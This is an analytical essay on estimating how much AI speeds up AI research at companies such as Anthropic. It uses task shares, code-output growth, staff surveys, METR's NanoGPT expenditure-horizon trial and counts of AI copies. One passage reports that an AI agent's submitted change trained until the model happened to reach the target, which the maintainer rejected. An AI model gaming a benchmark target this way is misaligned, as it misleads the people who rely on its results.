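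It's hard to say what "AI can do 90 percent of the tasks" implies without knowing how much human time those tasks still take.

### Why published shares are not f

Companies publish several kinds of percentage that look like f. Suppose the imaginary company has 1,000 people and 10,000 AI workers, with f = 0.5 and ρ = −2. AI does the tasks that filled 50 percent of people's hours before it arrived, but it now does 10,000 of every 11,000 hours' worth of work, or 91 percent. If the company values each kind of work by how much it would lose from having slightly less of it, AI's share of the value is about 1 percent, because the company has far more AI work than it needs.

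The correct value of f is 50 percent. Using 91 percent instead gives a labor equivalent of 11,000, nearly four times the correct 2,814. Treating AI's share of the work as f always gives exactly L + A, as if the company needed all of the work equally and there were no bottleneck.

A survey of how people spend their time now can't measure f directly either, because once AI labor is plentiful, people spend no time on the automated tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking automation at AI companies, includes researcher time allocation among its metrics. Time records would show f if they began before AI took over the work, because f is the share of hours that people have since moved to other tasks.

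The value of f also depends on which tasks are included. Lifland understands the AI 2027 multiplier to cover whatever researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI's research abilities, and he was inclined to leave out data collection by other people. Including that work, which may be harder to automate, would give a lower f for the same company.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts to provide a shared list of AI research tasks. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, which economists often use to study automation. Its tasks for computer scientists are too vague to track AI research, so Epoch AI wrote more than sixty specific ones, such as monitoring training runs and catching problems as they arise. It rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement).

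Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of tasks on the list that AI has automated. That fraction would differ from f because each task counts once, however many hours it takes. It also depends partly on how the compilers divided the tasks. They split a task when they thought its parts would become automated at very different times, and they went into more detail where research taste is involved. Splitting one hard task into five would lower the fraction without any change in the AI. Epoch AI also warns that the ratings are subjective and that the tasks themselves may change. For example, AIs that communicate in other ways might not need to write memos.

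### Anthropic's 26 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of its own research based on Epoch AI's scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and concluded that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is level 4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude had reached at least level 3, where it does large parts of a task under close human direction.

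With f = 0.26 and unlimited AI labor, the formula gives an uplift of 1.35 in fixed proportions and 1.57 at ρ = −2. With f = 0.90, the uplifts are 10 and 32. But neither 26 percent nor 90 percent is f, because both shares describe work in which people still take part. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. If f covered only work that needs no human time, it would be close to zero, and so would the gain.

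The published percentages in Anthropic's index fit very different uplifts, depending on the supervision times put into the formula. If level 4 work takes people a fifth of the original time and nothing else has become faster, the uplift is 1.26 in fixed proportions and 1.33 at ρ = −2. If level 3 work also takes half of the original time, the uplift is 2.1 and 2.2, respectively. These supervision times are guesses that the index doesn't test. The index also describes the work people do now, whereas the weights in f come from the work they did before AI.

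Other evidence suggests that 1.35 to 1.57 is too low. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

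Progress normally speeds up by less than labor grows, so the labor equivalent probably grew by a factor of more than 1.7. An f that was under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August can't account for that. METR's estimate is very uncertain, partly because the benchmarks use tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. But METR learned that Anthropic's researchers use the company's models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous work contributes much less. If so, most of the gain comes from tasks that people and AI do together, which the 26 percent largely leaves out.

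## Estimating equivalent labor from work already done with AI

A company that can't estimate f can still compare what its staff produced before AI with what they produce now. Given a rule that relates output to labor, it can convert this comparison into a labor equivalent, which includes the tasks that people and AI do together.

Code is the easiest output to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

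In July 2026, Kwa worked out how much a researcher's total output must have risen if the eightfold figure were accurate and a new line of code were worth as much as an old one.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Let M be the factor by which code output has grown, and b the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa uses b = 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift is:

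U = M^b = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The imaginary company's code output would rise from 20,000 to 160,000 units a week, while its other work would stay at 20,000 units. That gives it a serial labor equivalent of 2.83.

The result depends heavily on b, the share of researchers' time that coding took. The uplift is 1.87 if b is 30 percent and 4.29 if it is 70 percent, and it exceeds 2 only if b is more than a third. Kwa keeps b at 0.5 throughout but says a more thorough analysis should vary it. Assuming that AI helps only with coding lowers the estimate. If AI also made all other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22.

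### Why σ hardly matters at this level of output

When f is known and AI labor is abundant, the elasticity of substitution, σ, can change the labor equivalent several times over. It makes little difference here. For each value of σ, Kwa calculates how much faster an hour of coding must have become for researchers to end up with eight times the code, assuming that they divide their time sensibly:

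| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At σ = 0.5, coding and other work are complements, so researchers spend less time coding when it gets faster. Their coding time falls from 20 hours a week to about 7, so each hour has to yield 23 times as much for them to produce eight times the code. The last of the extra code is worth little to them, but they gain 13 hours a week for other work. At σ = 2, their coding time rises to 33 hours a week, and each hour has to yield only 4.8 times as much. They value the extra code more but have less time for other work. The uplift is 2.75 at σ = 0.5 and 2.91 at σ = 2.

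This agreement is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, Kwa derives an approximation:

change in ln U ≈ b(1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

A higher σ has two opposing effects on the bracket. It implies that more of the extra code came from longer hours and less from faster coding, which lowers the estimate in proportion to ln M. It also makes any given speedup more valuable, which raises the estimate in proportion to (ln M)²/2. The effects cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39, which is very close to Anthropic's figure of 8. METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows that the uplift stays within 3 percent of 2.83 for any σ from 0.5 to 2.

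They don't cancel at much higher levels of output. If Anthropic's engineers merged 64 times as much code, the uplift would be 3.8 at σ = 0.5, 8 for Cobb-Douglas and 17 at σ = 2. Kwa estimates that the true multiple had already passed 10 by the end of the second quarter, so the method is likely to become less informative as code output grows.

The method also works less well with data on coding speed than with data on code output. If a company knew only that an hour of coding yielded eight times as much as before, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 2.2 to 4.5. Code output is more informative because it also depends on how many hours people choose to spend coding, which reflects how much they value extra code.

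The same calculation limits how low σ can plausibly be. At σ = 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would spend about 1.4 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and do it 114 times as fast as before, which Kwa finds implausible. He thinks it reasonable that they spend more than 17 percent of their time coding and code less than 23 times as fast as before, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. Records of how researchers spend their time would settle the value of σ. For example, if the share of time spent coding had not changed, σ would be about 1.

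### Code of different value

So far every line of code has counted the same, but AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick plot, more than code for a large experiment, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa therefore splits coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work, treats the two as complements with σ = 0.5, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

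Suppose researchers used to divide their 20 weekly coding hours equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. For total output to grow eightfold, low-stakes coding must have become 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Researchers would now spend about 5 hours a week on low-stakes code and 15 on high-stakes code, writing nearly 12 times as much low-stakes code as before and about 4 times as much high-stakes code. Together these increases are worth as much as a 6.2-fold increase in both kinds, and the uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

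If low-stakes code used to take 90 percent of coding time, the uplift is 2.33, and if it took 30 percent, the uplift is 2.66. Kwa thinks the true share lies between these, because a lower share would require low-stakes coding to have become more than 45 times as fast, and a higher share would leave too little time for code review and large experiments. The uplift estimates also depend on how well the two kinds of code substitute for each other. At a share of 30 percent, varying the elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 2 changes the uplift by up to 17 percent.

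### How much of the new code counts

The estimates above assume that M is 8. Kwa gives several reasons why it might be lower, and the easiest to measure is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In early 2025, a METR trial randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Ten developers finished tasks of both kinds, and their AI-assisted changes had 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines as their other changes (95 percent confidence interval). If AI lengthened Anthropic's code by a factor of 1.83, in the middle of that range, output would have risen only 4.4-fold, and the estimate for mixed code would fall to between 1.84 and 2.08.

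Kwa doubts that wordier AI code inflates the growth in code per person by more than a factor of about two. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and the newer models don't seem much wordier, so the later growth must mostly have other causes. He concedes that code may get more bloated once people no longer have time to read it.

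Evidence from outside Anthropic also points to longer code. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that projects that adopted coding agents as their first AI tool added 77 percent more lines a month but made 36 percent more commits (saved bundles of related changes), or about 30 percent more lines per commit. Measured code complexity rose by 35 percent.

Some new code works but adds little to the research, like the dashboards that nobody would build by hand. In Kwa's formula, each additional piece of code is already worth less, so he would discount the estimate further only if people write more of this code than is worth their time. They might, because coding has become more fun. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Inexperience with AI explains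 part of that error and wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. But Kwa expects the distortion from badly spent time to grow with uplift, whereas wordy code inflates the figures by a roughly constant factor.

The count of engineers could also be misleading. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so salespeople who start coding would change the average. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to matter much.

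His colleague Nate Rush gives these doubts more weight. Rush guesses that if AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of the code is worth very little, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and "then the argument falls apart". With b = 0.5, a 2.5-fold increase gives an uplift of 1.58. Rush also thinks that no single measure can show what is happening this early. Kwa still believes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, and his central guess is about 2.5. They mainly disagree about how much of the new code is as valuable as the old, which the production function can't determine.

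### What staff estimate

Anthropic also asked its own staff to estimate productivity uplift for its report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152 percent and a median of 100 percent, as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). As multiples, the mean is about 2.5 and the median is 2. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says there were 16 respondents. If so, the one answer of 700 percent contributes 44 of the 152 points in the mean.

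In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would with no AI at all, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude the dashboards, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may still be estimating how long their current tasks would take by hand. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat below four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

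The typical answer doubled in the few months between the two surveys. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this pace would mean a 16-fold rise in a year. He doubts the absolute size of the gains because the survey was informal and the heaviest AI users were more likely to answer.

Anthropic also asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. These respondents are not necessarily the people who reported fourfold gains, but the two results are compatible because a tool can greatly speed up a researcher without being able to replace one.

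METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers asked three questions about value, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2, as mentioned earlier. METR expected higher answers to the question about hiring copies of oneself than to the one about extra months of work, but didn't clearly find this. The distinction between serial and parallel labor equivalents may be too fine for a questionnaire to capture.

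METR also had reasons to suspect that the survey answers were too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have stronger views about AI than most.

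Greenblatt's estimate is far below Anthropic's. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed that AI's serial labor equivalent at Anthropic was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. A few weeks earlier, in *My picture of the present in AI*, he had put the engineering figure at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. He reached the 1.55 by judgment rather than calculation and has low confidence in it. But he thinks that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe it was 4, he would expect AI to be able to automate all coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

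| Source | Who estimated | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Productivity uplift | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Output on projects they would have done anyway | Median about 4 |
| METR | 349 technical workers | Value of work, with and without AI | Medians 1.4 to 2 |
| Greenblatt | Himself | Serial labor equivalent for Anthropic | 1.55 |
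| Kwa | Himself, from merged code | Serial labor equivalent for Anthropic, from coding agents alone | About 2.5 |

In Kwa's formula with b = 0.5, an uplift of 2.5 corresponds to 6.25 times as much useful code, and an uplift of 1.55 to 2.4 times as much. If AI helps only with coding, Kwa's 2.5 implies that 78 percent of the new output is as valuable as the old code was, and Greenblatt's 1.55 implies 30 percent. An uplift of 4 is possible only if all of the eightfold rise in code output counts and AI has also doubled the speed of everything else researchers do.

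Timing explains little of the gap between the estimates. Greenblatt made his in April and Kwa's covers the second quarter, but Kwa's formula already gives 2.4 for the first quarter's 5.8-fold code output.

An experiment would be the best way to choose among these numbers, but METR (2026) considers the results of its newer trial unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed people who gain a lot from it. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it can't reliably time developers who run several AI agents at once. On the evidence so far, an uplift of about 1.5 to 2.5 at Anthropic in spring 2026 seems more likely than 4. The figure of 4 comes only from staff self-reports, which Anthropic expects to be too high.

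### From writing code to releasing software

If much of the new code adds little value, the gains should shrink between writing the code and finishing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records and public activity to find out when each developer adopted an AI tool, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own, activity rose by these factors:

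| Activity | Times the level without AI | Uplift in Kwa's formula (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | – |
| Releases | 1.3 | – |

Kwa's method would put these developers' uplift at 4.2 if one counts lines of code, but at 1.7 if one counts commits. Neither is the right unit for AI research, but the difference shows how much an estimate can depend on what a company chooses to count. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code 8.4-fold, close to Anthropic's figure, but raised releases by only 20 percent.

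Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, because software passes through several stages and people still have to review the code and manage the release. Demirer and colleagues use a CES function to combine the output of each stage with the human effort at the next, and their results fit a σ of 0.25. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, but his σ measures something different: how readily a researcher can substitute coding for the rest of the job. His lower bound also depends on the eightfold rise being real.

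If σ were 0.25 in Kwa's formula as well, useful code could grow eightfold only if an hour of coding yielded about 270 times as much as before, and researchers would spend 1.5 percent of their time coding. This isn't credible, so if coding and other research are such strong complements, many of the new lines must be padding or have little value. With a tenfold coding speedup, researchers would want only about three times as much code. Their uplift would still be 2, because they could spend the hours they saved on other work. The small rise in releases suggests that the GitHub developers didn't manage to use their saved hours as effectively, or didn't try to.

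The comparison with AI companies is loose. Researchers often write code to run one experiment and interpret the result, with no equivalent of a release. The study leaves out most internal company software, and its estimated gains were larger for less active developers, who probably have little in common with Anthropic's engineers. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has risen but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users need time to find them, and the data can't show which.

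### Pricing AI work in human hours

Another way to avoid counting code is to give AI a problem with a measurable result and estimate what people would have charged for the same improvement. METR defines an AI agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve equal progress. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight specific chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Together, the six took about 140 hours and cut training time by 9.8 percent, or 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort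 behind every record, then raised those estimates to match the contributors' own, which gave about 16 hours for each 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent.

METR then had six AI models work on the March 2026 record, with budgets of about $10,000 each, including experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent improvements were timing noise. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

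At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, and Opus 4.8 makes about as much progress with the same money. Beyond that budget, people are cheaper. The 1.5 percent Opus 4.8 had gained by the end of its run would have taken a person about 24 hours and cost about $3,750, well under half of what METR spent. METR estimates that people have put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun, so agents working alone have contributed little.

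A company can't get more improvement just by running the agent again. METR attributes this to agents finding only certain kinds of improvement, which leaves fewer for a second run to find. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, which the contest's maintainer called "fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He rejected several others as brittle, including one that trained until the model happened to reach the target.

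The results depend strongly on the estimated cost of human progress. If a 1 percent improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's figure leaves out the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the research they borrowed from others. It also leaves out their computing costs, because they had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. The agents ran experiments almost continuously, and those experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would be much cheaper but wouldn't raise the horizon dramatically.

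METR also describes a related measure, the cost saving. A sensible company would switch from the agent to people once an extra dollar spent on people brought more progress. The saving is what people would have charged for the agent's share of the progress, minus what the agent cost. METR thinks this reflects the agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but it is harder to estimate.

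Both measures cover only what AI does alone. METR would like to add a curve for people working with AI, which is how Anthropic's researchers mostly use it, but the experiment would be hard to organize. The expenditure horizon also exists only if the agent's returns diminish faster than a person's. If agents kept finding improvements as readily as people do, people would never become more cost-effective, and METR would have to describe AI labor as it does human labor, by the cost of each further 1 percent improvement.

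## Counting AI researchers: copies, speed and quality

The formulas that turn an automated task share into a labor equivalent take the number of AI workers, A, as given. Forecasters estimate A by calculating how many copies of an AI system a company's chips can run. But a copy isn't necessarily equivalent to one researcher, because it may think faster than a person, repeat what other copies are doing, or have worse ideas about what to try.

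### From training chips to copies

Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips needed to train a leading system at the time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

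A calculation with round inputs gives a figure of this size. Suppose a training run takes 3×10²⁵ operations spread over 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. The chips must then do 3×10¹⁸ operations a second. To find out how many copies they can run, one needs the size of the system, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). Four assumptions link size to training cost:

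- Processing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes 1.5 operations per parameter.
- Learning from a token takes three times as much computing as processing it.
- Developers train on 20 tokens for every parameter, a rule of thumb from a 2022 DeepMind study.
- Learning to do longer tasks multiplies the cost of training by 1.5 but adds nothing to the cost of running the system.

With p parameters, training takes 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 20 × p², or 135p², operations. A run of 3×10²⁵ operations therefore produces a system with about 471 billion parameters, which needs 7.07×10¹¹ operations per token. The training chips can generate 4.24 million tokens a second, enough for 424,000 copies at ten tokens a second. In general:

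copies = √(60 × training operations) / (tokens per second per copy × seconds of training)

Because of the square root, a training run 100 times larger, over the same four months, yields ten times as many copies. The company has 100 times as many chips, but the system is ten times bigger, so each copy needs ten times as much computing power to run. A run of 3×10²⁷ operations gives 4.2 million copies, which is consistent with Forethought's expectation of many millions within a few years.

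*Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* uses the same method with different inputs and gets 23 million tokens a second, or about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. This is close to the first count, but these copies do more than five times as much thinking in total because each one runs faster. A count of copies is therefore hard to interpret without their speed.

For comparison, Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of research on AI software. It starts from total attendance of 63,000 at 14 major AI conferences in 2023. Some people went to several, so between 16,000 and 63,000 individuals attended, and Forethought reasons that most researchers attend none of these conferences in a given year. Few of these researchers work on the most capable systems, whereas a company could assign most of its AI copies to that work.

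Forethought also warns that the first AI able to do all of this research may need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the gap to close soon, because the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that pace, going from 3,000 expert-equivalents to 300,000 on the same chips takes a little over three years. Forethought guesses that automated research could cut the doubling time to a month or two, which would shorten this to about a year or less. But this guess depends on already having a large supply of automated researchers.

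### Trading headcount for speed

The parallelization exponent, λ, converts headcount into speed. Multiplying the number of researchers by n is equivalent to making the original researchers n^λ times as fast. The manager at the imaginary company thought 4,000 people would get as much done as her 1,000 would at double speed, which implies a λ of 0.5.

| λ | 1,000 researchers equal one researcher working | 1,000 researchers equal 100 researchers working |
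|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 0.4 | 16 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 32 times as fast | 3.2 times as fast |
| 0.55 | 45 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast |

Greenblatt used comparisons like these to argue against a median of 0.4 for λ, which another forecaster had proposed. That forecaster had also mentioned possible evidence for values as low as 0.2. A value of 0.4 implies that 1,000 average OpenAI researchers would achieve only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which Greenblatt finds implausible. He might just about believe it if the one researcher were the company's best, but λ compares people of the same quality. At 0.2, one average researcher working four times as fast would match all 1,000, which he finds even less plausible.

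But he finds it fairly reasonable that 1,000 researchers equal 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which also follows from a λ of 0.4. He objects to using one exponent all the way down to a single person, because the first few colleagues probably add much more than the thousandth does. At the sizes that matter for AI companies, his median for λ is about 0.55, and he considers 0.4 plausible.

λ could easily be 0.7 between one and 100 researchers and 0.4 between 100 and 1,000. Then 1,000 researchers would equal one working 63 times as fast, even though λ is only 0.4 for a company that is already large. An estimate of λ is therefore most trustworthy near the team sizes that it came from, and AI may multiply those sizes by hundreds.

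Part of the disagreement may be about what λ covers. Greenblatt meant only the loss from dividing work among people, and suspected that the other forecaster's number also included shortages of computing power. A modeler who uses the broader λ and then adjusts separately for compute will count the shortage twice. Suppose an exponent of 0.4 already reflects researchers queuing for chips. If the modeler then takes a square root to allow for fixed experiment compute, the combined exponent falls to 0.2, and a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up research by a factor of 4 instead of 16.

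The AI Futures Model uses a default crowding penalty of about 0.5 for coding labor. Kwa suggested that AI systems might coordinate better than people and so lose less to crowding. One of the model's developers agreed that the penalties for AI systems and people should ideally differ.

λ also affects how a company should run its chips. Suppose the AI can do every research task, and a copy at ten tokens a second is worth one ordinary researcher. At λ = 0.5, replacing 1,000 researchers with 424,000 copies is worth making them about 21 times as fast. If the same chips can instead run 42,400 copies at 100 tokens a second, the gain is a factor of 65. A tenfold trade of copies for speed multiplies the serial labor equivalent by 10^(1−λ), which is 3.2 here and about 4 at λ = 0.4. Whenever λ is below 1, a company should prefer fewer, faster copies, as far as its chips allow it.

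### Work that extra researchers can't speed up

A power law such as n^λ has diminishing returns but no ceiling, so a company with enough researchers could reach any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

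Trammell proposes that useful research labor is the smaller of the number of researchers a company has and the number whose work its methods can divide up, coordinate and combine. He calls these methods parallelization technology and gives the example of Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. If the company's methods can organize only 100,000 of its 424,000 copies, the rest add nothing. At λ = 0.5, the gain over 1,000 researchers then falls from a factor of 21 to 10.

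He sees two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that some computations in experiments and training runs must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Faster thinking doesn't shorten them either, so the factor of 65 above is also too high if researchers spend much of their time waiting for results. The second bottleneck is coordination, because a million AI researchers need to come up with a million plans that don't overlap, and to learn from one another's results.

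Trammell thinks AIs will in some respects be much better than people at working in parallel. New copies can start with everything existing copies know, and they can share code and experiment logs without a training period. He expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but the number would still be finite.

Historical estimates of λ can't rule out such a ceiling. Trammell thinks methods for dividing up research have usually improved quickly enough that the number of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, the data come from a period when the ceiling didn't bind. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for the same length of time. The results would show at what size extra agents start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.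 Until someone runs the experiment, a λ estimated from human teams is a weak basis for predicting what hundreds of thousands of copies could do.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

A thought experiment from 2025 approaches the question from the other direction, by asking what a company would lose if its researchers became fewer, slower and worse. It compares three companies that use the same total amount of computing. Each has a different amount of time, so the one with the least time has the most chips:

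| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All median | Mixed | All world-class |
| Time | 1 week | About a year | About 50 years |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. It has around 300 experienced people and perhaps a fifth of the best 1,000 in the world, but most of its staff are people a company could hire in a few years by offering high salaries. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who are as good as the best people and work 50 times as fast. That speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock.

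The thought experiment's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its time to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar step, with the same gain in speed and a larger gain in headcount, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold. The author's best guess is about 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly slowed but full automation would barely speed up NormalCorp has to explain why today's companies happen to be right at the point where more labor stops helping.

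The author's guesses of 10 and 20 amount to assuming that, with total computing fixed, progress rises roughly with the square root of labor. At λ = 0.5, SlowCorp's disadvantage in speed and headcount is a factor of 50 × 5^0.5, or 112, and AutomatedCorp's advantage is 50 × 50^0.5, or 354. Their square roots are about 10.6 and 18.8. The differences in quality should increase both factors, which would make the assumed exponent somewhat lower than a half.

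One commenter objected that SlowCorp is the wrong comparison because it has 625,000 chips per researcher, no established way to use them, and too little time for a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. Current methods suit the current ratio of people to chips. The commenter argued that if AI development had always faced SlowCorp's constraints, companies would have automated far more of their experiments, found ways to finish huge training runs in a day, and developed reasoning models a year or two earlier. The commenter agreed that progress would still be slower than it is now, but had no idea by how much.

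This is a serious problem for the tenfold guess, because most of its appeal comes from picturing a company in chaos. The problem also applies to AutomatedCorp, whose researchers would at first use methods designed for a much smaller workforce. But AutomatedCorp would have 50 years of working time to adapt, so the mismatch should hurt it less.

If NormalCorp had balanced its spending on people and chips, a huge increase in labor alone might also soon run into a shortage of chips. The author doubts that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without one input clearly becoming the only thing that matters, and because companies can't hire people who think 50 times as fast. The same commenter replied that computing power grew gradually, which gave researchers time to adjust.

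To test whether the human stage is special, the author imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than people and have only median researchers. These aliens could run the same thought experiment about becoming like us. Unless there is some reason to think that humans are closer than the aliens to the point where more labor stops helping, the step from them to us should look about the same as the equivalent step up from us. The argument assumes we have no such evidence, so a real measurement of how research responds to extra labor would override it.

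Another commenter thought that a speedup of 10 was more likely than 20, because a thousand AI research groups might each find the same 20 insights, and the work of managing them could grow faster than their number. The author replied that even at λ = 0.4, about the harshest value the author had heard of, 50 times as many workers are still worth a fivefold gain in speed, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times as fast. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed, so λ affects it less than it affects a forecast that counts only copies. The waiting times for experiments that Trammell describes are a bigger threat to that advantage.

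### Pricing a better researcher in ordinary ones

Neither λ nor the number of copies accounts for differences in ability. Forecasters have adjusted for quality in three ways, each of which sets a rate for trading off researchers' quality against their number.

The AI Futures Model puts research taste on a scale where a median researcher scores 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile scores 3.7. Each standard deviation between them multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model multiplies the company's average taste by the rate at which it gets experiments done, so doubling taste doubles research effort. At λ = 0.5, the company would need four times as many coders to get the same result if it had all the chips it wanted, or 16 times as many if chips are fixed and effort rises with the square root of labor.

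When AI taste improves, AIs take over from the researchers whose taste is worse, and everyone else keeps choosing their own experiments. If taste at a company follows the model's bell-shaped distribution of researchers, the average changes like this:

| AI's position among researchers | AI's taste | Research effort, compared with no AI taste |
|---|---|---|
| 16th percentile | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Median | 1 | 1.12 |
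| 84th percentile | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| 98th percentile | 2.33 | 2.14 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.38 |

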